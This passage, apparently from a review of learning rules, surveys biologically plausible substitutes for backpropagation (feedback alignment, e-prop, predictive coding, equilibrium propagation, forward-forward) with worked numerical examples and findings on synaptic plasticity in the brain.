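| Stage | w1 | w2 | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| w1 reaches zero | 0 | 2.18 | 0 | −2 |
| Error is largest | −1.01 | 1.45 | −1.46 | −3.46 |
| w2 reaches zero | −1.75 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| End | −2.09 | −0.95 | 2 | 0 |

The output stays too low throughout, so the feedback keeps lowering w1. Once w1 is negative, the hidden activity is negative too, and the update to w2, which follows the true gradient, starts to lower w2. When w2 falls below zero, it has the same sign as the feedback weight, and lowering w1 now raises the output. The feedback becomes useful because the forward weight w2 changes, while the feedback weight stays fixed.

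The detour is long because w2 starts large and with the wrong sign. If both weights start near zero, w1 goes to about −1.41 and w2 to about −1.42, and the output rises steadily from 0 to 2. Lillicrap and colleagues similarly started their linear network with forward weights between −0.01 and 0.01.

The feedback to a layer of many hidden neurons is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction. Feedback helps if it points within 90 degrees of the direction that backpropagation would send. In the linear network, the angle between the two began at about 90 degrees and soon shrank, though it never reached zero. Lillicrap and colleagues explain this by tracing how the random feedback weights influence the output weights. The feedback weights shape the changes in the first layer's weights, which shape the hidden activity, which in turn shapes the changes in the output weights. To show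 this, they trained the first layer alone, then the output layer alone, and then the first layer again. The first layer learned effectively only the second time, after the output weights had adapted.

But alignment is not guaranteed. *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (2021) analysed two-layer networks and found that the weights align with the random feedback only if training includes regularization, which typically penalises large weights. The two-weight chain can also learn without aligning. If it starts at w1 = 1 and w2 = 3, the output is too high, and the feedback of −0.7 wrongly raises w1. But w2 follows its true gradient and falls fast enough to compensate. The weights end near 1.94 and 1.03, which gives the right output even though w2 still has the opposite sign to the feedback weight. Good performance therefore doesn't show that the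 hidden layer received useful error signals.

On handwritten digits, Lillicrap and colleagues measured an average test error of 2.1% for feedback alignment and 2.4% for backpropagation. They had tuned the starting weights and learning rate for backpropagation, but they also chose the scale of the feedback weights by hand and stopped training when backpropagation began to overfit. The small difference is not evidence that random feedback is better. When they randomly removed half of the forward and feedback connections, so that two neurons had a 25% chance of being connected both ways, feedback alignment's error was 2.4%. Feedback alignment can therefore work when only some connections run both ways, as in the cortex.

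Hidden neurons trained with feedback alignment also developed features similar to those from backpropagation, so making the feedback more biologically plausible did not make the features easier to interpret. Marblestone and colleagues regard feedback alignment as a component for biological models rather than a complete model, because it does not specify how neurons represent or use errors.

### Sending the error straight to each layer

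With several hidden layers, feedback alignment still passes errors backward one layer at a time. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sent the output error directly to every hidden layer through its own fixed random weights, so the hidden layers can update in parallel once the error is available. Direct feedback alignment reached zero training error even in very deep networks. In fully connected networks, its test performance on digits and small photographs was almost as good as backpropagation's. A later variant sends each layer a random projection of the target instead of the error, so the hidden layers need not wait for the output.

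The weakness of fixed feedback is that it does not account for how a hidden neuron's effect on the output changes with the input. Suppose a hidden neuron affects the output only through one neuron in the next layer, and for a particular image that second neuron is inactive because its summed input is below zero. Slightly changing the first neuron would not change the output, so backpropagation sends it an error of zero, but direct feedback alignment still sends it the usual random multiple of the output error. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* that this mismatch grows with depth.

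Their results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, fit that explanation. In a network with four trained layers, direct feedback alignment reached 71.6% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for backpropagation. In a much deeper network, backpropagation improved to 92.2%, but direct feedback alignment fell to 60.6%.

Lin and colleagues tried to correct the mismatch by giving each hidden layer a small helper network that learns to predict the correct answer from that layer's activity. The slope of the helper's output determines the feedback, which varies with the input. This raised accuracy to 78.6% in the smaller network and 81.5% in the deeper one. However, computing the slope requires using the helper's weights in reverse, so the method still needs weight transport, though on a smaller scale.

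### Making the feedback match the forward weights

Other methods make the feedback weights resemble the forward ones. The least demanding is sign-symmetry, in which each feedback weight has the same sign as the corresponding forward weight but not the same size. In the original chain, a feedback weight of +1 gives a stand-in gradient of −1 for w1, which is half the true gradient but in the right direction. Marblestone and colleagues report that feedback with roughly the right signs works nearly as well as backpropagation on a variety of tasks, provided that some mechanism also normalises the synapses. Sign-symmetry still requires the sign of each forward weight to be transported to the feedback weight, so if w2 changes sign during training, its feedback weight has to change too.

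The Kolen-Pollack method, proposed in 1994, can produce the sizes as well. The update for w2 is the output error times the hidden activity. Both signals are also present at the two ends of the feedback connection, so the feedback weight can make the same change as w2. If both weights also shrink by a small fraction at each step, the difference between them disappears. For example, if the feedback weight starts at −0.7 and w2 at 2, shrinking both by 1% per step reduces the difference from 2.7 to about 0.02 after 500 steps.

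The weight mirror estimates the forward weights from random activity. If the hidden neuron's activity fluctuates randomly with a variance of 1, its contribution to the output neuron is w2 times that fluctuation, so the product of the two neurons' fluctuations averages w2. A feedback connection can learn this value from the activities of the two neurons it connects.

Both are gradient-matching rules, which use local signals to approximate the weight changes of backpropagation. In *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks*, Ikemoto (2026) objects that they need an extra process outside normal computing and learning. Ikemoto's networks need noisy neurons to work, so they already have the noise that a weight mirror requires. On a subset of the handwritten digits, their accuracy was within two percentage points of backpropagation's with up to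 four hidden layers. The errors still pass backward layer by layer, but through the estimated weights.

### Target propagation

Target propagation sends a target activity back to each layer instead of an error. The layer then changes its incoming weights to bring its activity closer to the target. To produce these targets, the feedback connections learn to invert the forward ones by reconstructing each layer's activity from the activity of the next layer.

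In the chain, the forward connection multiplies by 2, so a perfect inverse divides by 2. The output target of 2 becomes a hidden target of 1, and w1 increases because the hidden activity is only 0.5. In a large network, the learned inverse is never perfect. Suppose it multiplies by 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the output already matches its target of 1, nothing should change, but the inverse gives a hidden target of 0.6.

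Difference target propagation, introduced by Dong-Hyun Lee and colleagues in 2015, corrects for this. It applies the inverse to both the target and the actual output, then adds the difference to the current hidden activity. If the output is already right, the difference is zero and the hidden target stays at the current activity, 0.5. If the target is 2, the inverse gives 1.2 for the target and 0.6 for the actual output, so the hidden target is 0.5 + 1.2 − 0.6 = 1.1, which is close to the correct value of 1.

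Target propagation avoids copying forward weights, but its hidden targets still depend on the output's target. Max and colleagues list it among the methods that need separate phases. Al Mubasher and Awad classify feedback alignment and target propagation as approximate-gradient methods, separate from rules that use only variables available at the synapse.

The first update in the chain shows how much these methods differ. The learning rate is 0.1, the weight mirror has already learned w2, and the inverse is perfect:

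| Method | What returns from the output | w1 after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Error times w2 | 0.70 |
| Feedback alignment, direct or layer by layer | Error times a fixed random weight (−0.7) | 0.43 |
| Sign-symmetry | Error times the sign of w2 | 0.60 |
| Weight mirror | Error times a learned copy of w2 | 0.70 |
| Difference target propagation | A desired hidden activity | 0.55 |

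### Eligibility traces and e-prop

None of these methods explains how a synapse can learn from an error or reward that arrives after the relevant activity has ended. An eligibility trace is a temporary record of that activity, kept at the synapse. *Two-State Dynamical Synapses as a Physical Substrate for Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the trace accumulates recent joint activity of the two neurons and a later global signal converts it into a lasting change. If a trace fades by 10% per step, about 35% of it remains after ten steps, so a reward at that point still changes the weight. Bellec and colleagues cite some biological evidence for this, including calcium ions and activated enzymes that preserve a fading record of a neuron's recent activity, and experiments in which synapses changed only if a further signal followed.

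A simple trace credits all recent joint activity, whether or not it affected the result. Bellec and colleagues derived a better trace from the gradient itself. Their networks are recurrent and consist of spiking neurons. Each neuron adds up its incoming spikes in a voltage that gradually leaks away, and it fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. They proved that

gradient for a weight = sum over time of (learning signal × eligibility trace).

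The eligibility trace measures how the weight has influenced the receiving neuron's firing through that neuron's own past state. For the simplest neurons, it is a fading sum of the sending neuron's spikes, multiplied by the receiving neuron's current sensitivity to its input. The synapse can update the trace as time passes, without storing the whole sequence. The learning signal measures how the receiving neuron's firing at that moment changes the loss, including its later effects through other neurons.

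The equation is exact, but those later effects are not yet known. Bellec and colleagues therefore replace the exact learning signal with the current output error multiplied by a feedback weight for each neuron. Their method, e-prop, accounts for the influence of past activity that lasts within a neuron but ignores influence that passes through other neurons. The feedback weights can be copies of the output weights, fixed random numbers, or weights that learn in the same way as the output weights. The last two versions avoid weight transport.

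One test of e-prop used a task that experimenters had given to rodents. The animal passes a series of cues on its left and right and later has to turn to the side that had more of them. Each simulated trial lasted 2,250 milliseconds, with the cues in the first 1,050 milliseconds and learning signals of zero until the last 150. All three versions of e-prop learned the task, though they took somewhat longer than backpropagation through time. The networks relied on neurons whose threshold rises after each spike and recovers slowly, which preserves a record of earlier cues. Without such neurons, even backpropagation through time failed. On a standard speech-recognition test, e-prop performed nearly as well as backpropagation through time.

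After training with random feedback, a neuron's feedback weights correlated with how strongly it responded to left and right cues. Since these weights were chosen before training, they partly predicted what the neuron would come to respond to. This prediction is much weaker than the one Oja's theorem gives, but it concerns a recurrent network that learned a task.

### Learning to store a memory in synapses

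E-prop leaves out effects that pass through other neurons, so it also leaves out a form of memory held in the synapses. Some synapses transmit more strongly for about a second after a burst of spikes. This temporary change affects what the network computes, whereas an eligibility trace is usually only a record used for learning. A neuron's incoming weights determine when it fires, and its firing sets the state of its outgoing synapses. For the network to learn what to store in those synapses, the learning rule must credit the incoming weights for an effect that appears only when the outgoing synapses are next active.

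Diaz and Hesse (2026), in *Local credit assignment through short-term synaptic states in spiking networks*, added a second eligibility trace that tracks this effect. The exact feedback for this trace requires a neuron's outgoing weights and the output weights of all its targets. They replaced it with the sign of the neuron's existing random feedback weight, multiplied by a constant. At first, the weighted agreement between these signs and the correct ones was 53%, barely above chance. After 300 updates it was at least 92%, because the forward weights had adapted as they do in feedback alignment.

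In their main test, delayed association, the network receives one of two cues and has to report which one it was after a delay of 800 milliseconds. Just before the report, all the input groups send the same burst of spikes, so the answer has to come from stored information. The results for networks of 100 neurons, where chance is 0.50, were:

| Task | e-prop | Extended e-prop | Backpropagation through time |
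|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed association, no initial preference | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Delayed association, random initial weights | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Delayed comparison of two cues | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Counting cues on two sides | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Plain e-prop stayed at chance on delayed association only when no neuron initially preferred either cue. With random initial weights, some neurons responded more to one cue, and e-prop learned to use the difference this left in the synapses, but it could not learn to create such a difference. When Diaz and Hesse removed the path through the synaptic states from backpropagation through time, it also stayed at chance without an initial preference, which confirms that plain e-prop failed because it lacked this path.

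The tests were small, with 20 to 200 neurons, a fixed delay and a choice between two answers. Plain e-prop did at least as well on delayed association when neurons with adaptable thresholds held the memory, and these need no second trace. The extension is therefore useful mainly for networks whose synapses already hold the memory. Its biological weak point is that information about the state of a neuron's outgoing synapses must reach its incoming ones. Fast signals from the axon to the cell body exist, but Diaz and Hesse say that nobody knows whether they can carry this information.

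## 1999 to 2022: networks that learn by settling, by predicting or layer by layer

Most of the substitutes for backpropagation described so far send an error or a target back to the hidden neurons as a separate signal. In predictive coding and equilibrium propagation, the target changes the network's activity instead. The neurons adjust to one another until their activity settles, and each synapse changes based on the activity of the two neurons it connects. Other methods need no signal from later layers because they give each layer its own training goal.

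### Predictive coding

In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published a model of the visual cortex in which each level of a hierarchy predicts the activity of the level below. The prediction error, the difference between actual and predicted activity, travels up to the higher level, which adjusts its activity to reduce the error. The model needed no targets. Whittington and Bogacz note in their 2019 review that it learned representations similar to those in the visual cortex from natural images.

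Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, adapted the idea to learning from targets. Their predictions run from the input towards the output, as in an ordinary forward pass. Each neuron of an ordinary network becomes a pair, a value neuron that holds the activity and an error neuron that holds the prediction error. The prediction for a neuron is the weighted sum of the activities in the layer before it, and the whole network has an energy:

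energy = ½ × sum over neurons of (activity − prediction)².

Training on one example has three steps:

1. Fix the input neurons at the input and the output neurons at the target.
2. Let the hidden activities change until the energy stops falling. Each hidden neuron's own error pulls its activity towards the prediction. The errors in the next layer, multiplied by the connecting weights, pull it towards a value that would predict that layer better.
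3. Change each weight by rate × the receiving neuron's error × the sending neuron's activity.

The third step is a Hebbian product in which one of the two neurons is an error neuron.

In the two-weight chain, the input is 1, w1 is 0.5, w2 is 2 and the target is 2. With the output fixed at 2 and the hidden activity written as h, the energy is ½(h − 0.5)² + ½(2 − 2h)². The forward pass gives h = 0.5, but the energy is lowest at h = 0.9. The hidden error is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the output error is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, w1 rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.04 and w2 by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018. Both changes are in the right direction. The hidden error equals the output error times w2, so the information missing at the first connection reached it as the hidden activity settled.

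### When predictive coding matches backpropagation

Backpropagation would have raised w1 by 0.2 and w2 by 0.05. Both methods use the same formula to compute the hidden error from the output error, but they apply it to different activities. Settling has moved the hidden activity from 0.5 to 0.9 and reduced the output error from 1 to 0.2.

Whittington and Bogacz showed that the two updates are both zero if the network already predicts the target perfectly, and nearly agree if its prediction is close or if the target has little influence on the hidden activity. To reduce that influence, one divides the squared output error in the energy by a large assumed output variance and raises the learning rate by the same factor. With a variance of 100, the hidden activity in the chain settles at 0.519, and the updates almost match. Whittington and Bogacz acknowledge that learning from such small errors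 is less biologically plausible.

Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models*, explain why a small disturbance helps. Before the target arrives, the network rests at its forward-pass activities, where all hidden errors are zero. When the target arrives, only the output error acts on the hidden neuron, so its activity starts to move exactly as gradient descent on the loss would move it. As soon as it has moved, its own error pulls it back and the match is lost. In their simulations, the mismatch in the weight updates grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the two resting states while that distance was small.

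An algorithm can therefore compute the exact gradient from the first movement alone. But the disturbance reaches the layers one after another, so the algorithm needs control signals to time each layer's update. Letting the network settle removes the need for these signals but only approximates the gradient.

Another way to get the exact gradient is to hold the predictions at their values from the forward pass while the errors settle. In the chain, the output error then stays at 1 and the hidden error settles at 2. The table compares the amounts that multiply the learning rate:

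| Method | Settled hidden activity | Amount for w1 | Amount for w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.5 (no settling) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Predictive coding | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Output variance of 100, rate raised to compensate | 0.519 | 1.92 | 0.50 |
| Fixed predictions | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

A drawback of the exact match is that the hidden activity no longer makes sense as an estimate, because a value of 2.5 would give an output of 5, far above the target. The network also has to store the values from its forward pass while it settles.

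Rosenbaum (2022), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, examined predictive coding with and without fixed predictions. In a five-layer network for handwritten digits, the ordinary version, without fixed predictions, was about as accurate as backpropagation, but its updates in the first two layers still differed substantially from the gradients after more than 100 settling steps. With fixed predictions and a step size of 1, the errors matched those of backpropagation exactly after as many steps as there were layers. Each error changes only once in this case, in the same order as in backpropagation. Rosenbaum therefore calls this version "just backpropagation with extra steps" and questions whether it is any more biologically plausible.

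*Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (2020) extended predictive coding's approximation of backpropagation from simple layered networks to any calculation that can be written as a graph of differentiable steps, which covers nearly all modern designs. The mathematical result holds under certain conditions, and the brain would have to meet them for the result to apply to it.

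*On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) gives the most biologically attractive condition so far. For a linear network with one output, the energy after settling equals the ordinary loss divided by a number s. With one hidden layer, s is 1 plus the sum of the squared output weights. In the chain, s is 1 + 2² = 5 and the loss is 0.5, so the settled energy is 0.1. Predictive coding can lower this energy by reducing the loss or by increasing s, so the update to w2 is 0.18 rather than a fifth of 0.5.

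If s stays close to 1, the two methods have almost the same gradients. Suppose 1,000 hidden neurons each have an output weight of about 1/1,000, as in one of the weight-scaling schemes that Innocenti and colleagues analysed. The squares add up to about 0.001, so s is about 1.001. For deeper networks with connections that skip layers, Innocenti and colleagues proved that the relative difference between the gradients shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width. They also measured close agreement in wide nonlinear networks, including transformers, the design behind current language models. The brain is much wider than it is deep, so it could meet the condition on width and depth without fixed predictions or tiny errors, but the proof assumes that the activities settle fully before any weight changes.

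Outside these conditions, predictive coding learns something different from backpropagation. Whittington and Bogacz trained a small linear network to associate pairs of noisy numbers. When they set the model's noise level equal for both numbers, the network learned the direction in which the pairs varied most, which is the first principal component that Oja's neuron also finds. When they set the noise level much higher for the target, the network learned the line that best predicts the target from the input, as backpropagation would.

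### Obstacles for the biological version

Predictive coding has its own form of weight transport. The prediction reaches the output through w2, and the output error returns through a connection of the same strength. If the two connections start equal, they stay equal, because the same product of activities changes both. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, removed the need for an equal start by giving the network separate backward weights that learn by a Hebbian rule. Accuracy on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing was almost the same as with exact copies of the forward weights.

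The standard model also requires each error neuron to connect to exactly one value neuron, which is hard to reconcile with the dense wiring of the cortex. Millidge replaced these pairs with learned connections between all the error and value neurons of a layer, with little or no loss of accuracy. But when all the simplifications were combined, performance fell in every test, and with one common nonlinear function it dropped almost to chance. Answering each objection separately therefore does not show that a single network could overcome them all.

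Error neurons would make a network easier to interpret if their strong responses marked something unexpected in the input. Rosenbaum tested this on a large image-recognition network and found that large prediction errors did not necessarily correspond to surprising features. An error in a hidden layer depends on the mismatch between the output and the label, and on the weights between that layer and the output, as well as on the image.

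### Equilibrium propagation

Predictive coding needs separate neurons for errors. Equilibrium propagation, which Scellier and Bengio (2017) introduced in *Equilibrium Propagation*, represents the error as a small change in the activity of ordinary neurons. It uses a Hopfield-type network with continuous activities, in which every connection runs both ways with the same weight. Leaving out the neurons' biases and nonlinear functions, the network's internal energy is

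E = ½ × sum of squared activities − sum over connected pairs of (weight × product of the two activities).

The loss is half the squared gap between the output and the target. The network minimises E + β × loss, where β sets how strongly the target pulls on the output. For each example:

1. In the free phase, fix the input, set β to zero and let the other activities settle. The settled output is the network's answer.
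2. In the nudged phase, give β a small positive value, which pulls the output slightly towards the target, and let the network settle again.
3. Change each weight by rate × (product of the two activities after the nudge − the same product before it) ÷ β.

A connection therefore strengthens if the two neurons are more active together when the output is slightly better. The original two-weight chain cannot show this, because activity would pass back and forth through a weight of 2 and grow without limit. Suppose instead that w1 is 0.6, w2 is 0.5, the input is 1 and the target is 1. In the free phase, the hidden activity settles at 0.8, since 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the output settles at 0.4, since 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The results for nudges of different strengths are:

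| Nudge β | Hidden activity | Output | Amount for w1 | Amount for w2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.971 | 0.743 | 0.171 | 0.402 |
| 0.1 | 0.835 | 0.471 | 0.353 | 0.731 |
| 0.01 | 0.804 | 0.408 | 0.395 | 0.793 |
| Exact gradient descent | | | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The method works because the connections are symmetric. A small extra input to either the hidden neuron or the output moves the other by 0.667 times that input. Raising w1 pushes the hidden neuron, which moves the output towards the target, so the loss falls at a rate of 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.4, where 0.6 is the gap between output and target. The nudge pushes the output by β × 0.6, which moves the hidden neuron by β × 0.667 × 0.6. Dividing by β gives the same 0.4. Kendall (2026), in *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model*, describes this symmetry as the reason the network needs no separate backward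 path.

A large nudge makes the calculation inaccurate in two ways. It narrows the gap between the output and its target, and multiplying two changed activities produces an extra term, the product of their changes. Both errors vanish as β approaches zero. Scellier and Bengio proved that, in this limit, the update equals the gradient for any network whose activity descends a smooth energy function, whether or not it has layers.

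An older method, contrastive Hebbian learning, compares the free phase with a phase in which the output is fixed at the target. This large disturbance can move the network to a different low point of the energy, and learning then usually deteriorates. A small enough nudge keeps the network near the original low point, but experimenters often use nudges far from zero. Scellier and Bengio set β to 1 for their network with one hidden layer and stopped the nudged phase after four settling steps. Their networks still learned to classify handwritten digits, so useful training does not require a close match to the gradient.

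Equilibrium propagation has an advantage as a model of the brain because the same neurons, following the same dynamics, compute both the answer and the learning signal. A synapse would still have to compare the activity of the two neurons it connects across two phases. Scellier and Bengio suggest that it could avoid storing the earlier value by tracking how the product of the two neurons' activities changes during the nudged phase. They relate this to spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which synaptic change depends on the relative timing of the two neurons' spikes. The network would then need a switch that allows synaptic change only during the nudged phase.

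Symmetric weights are a harder problem, and settling time also grows quickly with the number of layers. Real neurons do not simply descend an energy function either. Kendall addressed this last difficulty with the FitzHugh-Nagumo model, a simple description of how a neuron spikes and recovers. Kendall proved that a network of such neurons at rest still responds symmetrically to small currents, so a nudge can carry the gradient. The proof relies on symmetric connections and does not cover neurons that keep firing.

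### Training each layer on its own

The simplest way to avoid sending errors between layers is greedy layerwise training. The first layer learns to meet a goal that depends only on its own activity, then the second layer learns from the first layer's output, and so on. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh used unsupervised training of this kind to give deep networks a good starting point before adjusting all the layers together. Later methods left out the joint adjustment and trained the layers at the same time, while blocking errors from passing between them.

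A layer can learn about the task from a local classifier, which predicts the correct label from the layer's activity, like the helper networks of Lin and colleagues. The classifier's error trains both the classifier and the layer, which again involves weight transport on a small scale. In 2019 Arild Nøkland and Lars Eidnes combined local classifiers with a second local objective that makes examples with the same label produce similar activity.

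Local classifiers can also make a layer discard information that later layers could use. If an early layer processes only small patches, colour might be its best clue to whether a picture shows a ship or a frog. The layer could then drop outlines that are of little use on their own but that a later layer could have combined into a shape. Unlike backpropagation, a local classifier gives the early layer no signal that those outlines are useful.

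Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019), in *Putting An End to End-to-End*, proposed Greedy InfoMax, which instead trains each part of the network to preserve information. They divided a 50-layer network into three modules and let no errors pass between them. They split each image into a grid of overlapping patches, and each module turns every patch into a list of activities, its encoding. The module must then pick out the encoding of a patch further down in the same image from a set that also contains 16 encodings of random patches.

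The module gives each candidate a score, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct candidate's share of the total. If all 17 scores are equal, the share is 1/17 and the loss is 2.83. If the correct candidate scores 16 times as much as each of the others, its share is one half and the loss is 0.69. To reduce the loss, a module has to keep the properties that neighbouring patches have in common, such as the object or the lighting. Details peculiar to one patch do not help. Löwe and colleagues showed that reducing the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between neighbouring encodings, which measures how much can be learned about one encoding from the other.

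In their image test, greedy training with labels did worse than ordinary supervised training, but Greedy InfoMax did slightly better than training the whole network on the same kind of loss. They concluded that preserving information suits greedy training particularly well. But *LoCo* (2020) reports a significant loss of performance after applying the same separation to SimCLR, a stronger way of learning from unlabelled images.

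Greedy InfoMax is local only between modules, because backpropagation still passes errors through many layers inside each module. The loss also compares the current patch with patches from other images, so a biological version would need some way to keep the encodings of those patches available.

### The forward-forward algorithm

Hinton's forward-forward algorithm of 2022 trains every layer separately and replaces the backward pass with another forward pass. One pass uses positive data, such as an image together with its correct label. The other uses negative data, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer learns to respond strongly to positive data and weakly to negative data. The measure of its response is called goodness, the sum of its squared activities:

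goodness = a₁² + a₂² + … .

Beigzad and Verma (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward–Forward Learning*, give the rule that turns goodness into a decision. The layer's estimated probability that the data are positive is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(threshold − goodness)).

The probability p is one half when the goodness equals the threshold. The loss is −log p for positive data and −log(1 − p) for negative data.

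Suppose a layer has two neurons and a threshold of 3. Its input encodes whether the image shows a 1 or a 7 and whether the accompanying label is "1" or "7". Neuron A has weights of 1 from the image of a 1 and from the label "1". Neuron B has weights of 1 from the image of a 7 and from the label "7". All other weights are zero.

| | Image of a 1, label "1" | Image of a 1, label "7" |
|---|---|---|
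| Activities of A and B | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Sum of activities | 2 | 2 |
| Goodness | 4 | 2 |
| Probability of being positive | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Goodness after one update on each | 4.67 | 1.80 |

The activities add up to 2 in both cases, but the sum of their squares is larger for the correct label, because the activity is concentrated in a neuron that matches both the image and the label. To classify a new image, one can run the network with each possible label and choose the label with the highest goodness.

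The update in the last row follows from the gradient of the layer's own loss. For positive data, each weight changes by rate × 2(1 − p) × the receiving neuron's activity × the sending neuron's activity. For negative data, it changes by −rate × 2p × the same two activities. The rule is Hebbian for positive data and anti-Hebbian for negative data, and the size of the change depends on how wrong the layer's decision was. With a rate of 0.1, neuron A's weight from the label "1" rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.27 × 2 × 1, or about 0.11. The rule is strictly local in the sense that it uses no error from the output or later layers, but it does use p, which depends on every neuron in the layer.

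If the next layer received these activities unchanged, it could use their overall size to tell positive from negative data and would have nothing to learn. The algorithm therefore normalises them first. Dividing by their length turns (2, 0) into (1, 0) and (1, 1) into (0.71, 0.71). As *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) explains, this hides the first layer's classification but passes on its features. However, Giannitrapani and Frezza (2026) proved in *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* that normalising to a length of 1 makes the goodness of deeper layers collapse as the layers get wider, and that one should keep the average squared activity per neuron at 1 instead.

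They also asked when the sum of squares is the right measure. Suppose the neurons' summed inputs follow a bell curve around zero, with equal spread in all directions, and vary more for positive than for negative data. The sum of their squares contains everything needed for the best possible decision. In the networks that Giannitrapani and Frezza measured, which separated clean from distorted photographs, the spread for positive data was only 1.0 to 1.2 times that for negative data and was far from equal in all directions, so the original goodness suited those networks poorly.

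With some losses, the loss can also fall without the layer learning anything. Some versions use the difference between positive and negative goodness instead of a fixed threshold. Doubling every weight in the example would raise the goodness values from 4 and 2 to 16 and 8. The difference would grow from 2 to 8 and the loss would fall, although the layer would distinguish the two cases no better than before. Giannitrapani and Frezza found that scale grew 133-fold with such a loss and 1.4-fold with a fixed threshold. A goodness function that ignored overall scale produced better representations, but the threshold alone did not.

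Other variants change what goodness measures. *Function regression using the forward forward training and inferring paradigm* (2025) uses a version that compares the direction of a layer's activity with a fixed random direction, and another variant assigns groups of neurons to particular classes. In Hinton's version, a layer's goal is easy to state but doesn't determine what its neurons respond to. For example, one neuron with an activity of 2 gives the same goodness, 4, as four neurons with an activity of 1 each.

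### Gradient-matching rules and rules with other objectives

Forward-forward follows the exact gradient of a loss, as backpropagation does, but each layer has its own loss. Comparing learning rules therefore requires identifying both which loss a rule lowers and how closely it follows that loss's gradient. Al Mubasher and Awad likewise record a rule's relation to the gradient separately from the source of its objective. A gradient-matching rule lowers the loss at the network's output and makes exactly or nearly the same weight changes as backpropagation.

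| Group | Rules | What the grouping depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-matching | Kolen-Pollack method, weight mirror | Feedback weights that have converged |
| Gradient-matching | Predictive coding | Small output errors, a weak influence of the target, fixed predictions, or suitably scaled networks much wider than deep |
| Gradient-matching | Equilibrium propagation | Symmetric weights and a small nudge |
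| Output loss, looser match | Feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment, sign-symmetry, target propagation, e-prop, REINFORCE | How well the feedback approximates the gradient, or how many noisy trials the rule averages |
| Different objective | Hebbian storage, Oja's rule, the BCM rule, Foldiak's network, sparse coding, similarity matching | Patterns or statistics of the inputs |
| Different objective | Local classifiers, Greedy InfoMax, forward-forward | A goal for each layer or module |

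Predictive coding belongs to the first group only when its conditions hold. Otherwise, it lowers an energy whose gradient can differ from that of the output loss. The rules that match backpropagation more loosely still aim to reduce the output loss, but Millidge and colleagues point out that feedback alignment and target propagation do not converge to backpropagation.

A rule that makes exactly the same weight changes as backpropagation, from the same starting weights, produces the same network with the same features. Such a rule may help explain how brains learn, but it cannot make the trained network easier to understand. A rule with a different objective can produce different features, but researchers have to examine the trained neurons to find out whether those features are easier to interpret.

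## What recordings from learning brains show, 2015 to 2026

Recordings only partly support the idea that real synapses follow the simplest Hebbian rules. Synapses do respond to the activity of the neurons on either side, but some also depend on a separate signal in the receiving neuron's dendrites. In mice learning to control a display, that signal differed between neurons according to each neuron's effect on the display.

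### How real synapses change

Modellers have widely used spike-timing-dependent plasticity. As *Modeling somatic and dendritic spike mediated plasticity* describes it, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens when it fires just after. A synapse could follow this rule without any information about the task.

However, the rule may not describe normal brain activity well. Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* that the original experiments used isolated pairs of spikes, one pair per second. With denser, more realistic spiking, the results look more like the BCM rule, in which strong activity strengthens a synapse and weaker activity weakens it. Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025) note in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*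 that Hebbian rules of this kind do not necessarily improve an animal's performance.

A rule found in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, differs more from Hebb's rule. Neurons in the hippocampal area CA1 receive much of their input from neighbouring CA3, where many cells fire when the animal is in a particular place. The outer dendrites of a CA1 neuron sometimes produce a long electrical event called a plateau potential. According to *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens*, a single plateau can strengthen the inputs from CA3 cells that were active within seconds before or after it. Neuroscientists call this behavioural-timescale synaptic plasticity. If a mouse runs at 20 centimetres per second, inputs active two seconds before the plateau represent a place 40 centimetres back.

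The plateau occurs in the receiving neuron, so the rule is local in the wider sense, but the trigger comes from another region, the entorhinal cortex. Jang and colleagues explain that inputs from this region set off the plateaus and can carry information about cues that predict reward. This would account for the unusually large number of CA1 cells that respond to rewarded places. Galloni and colleagues note that plateaus can also weaken synapses, and that local inhibitory neurons can suppress plateaus. This form of learning resembles a three-factor rule with an eligibility trace, except that the third signal arrives at one neuron at a time.

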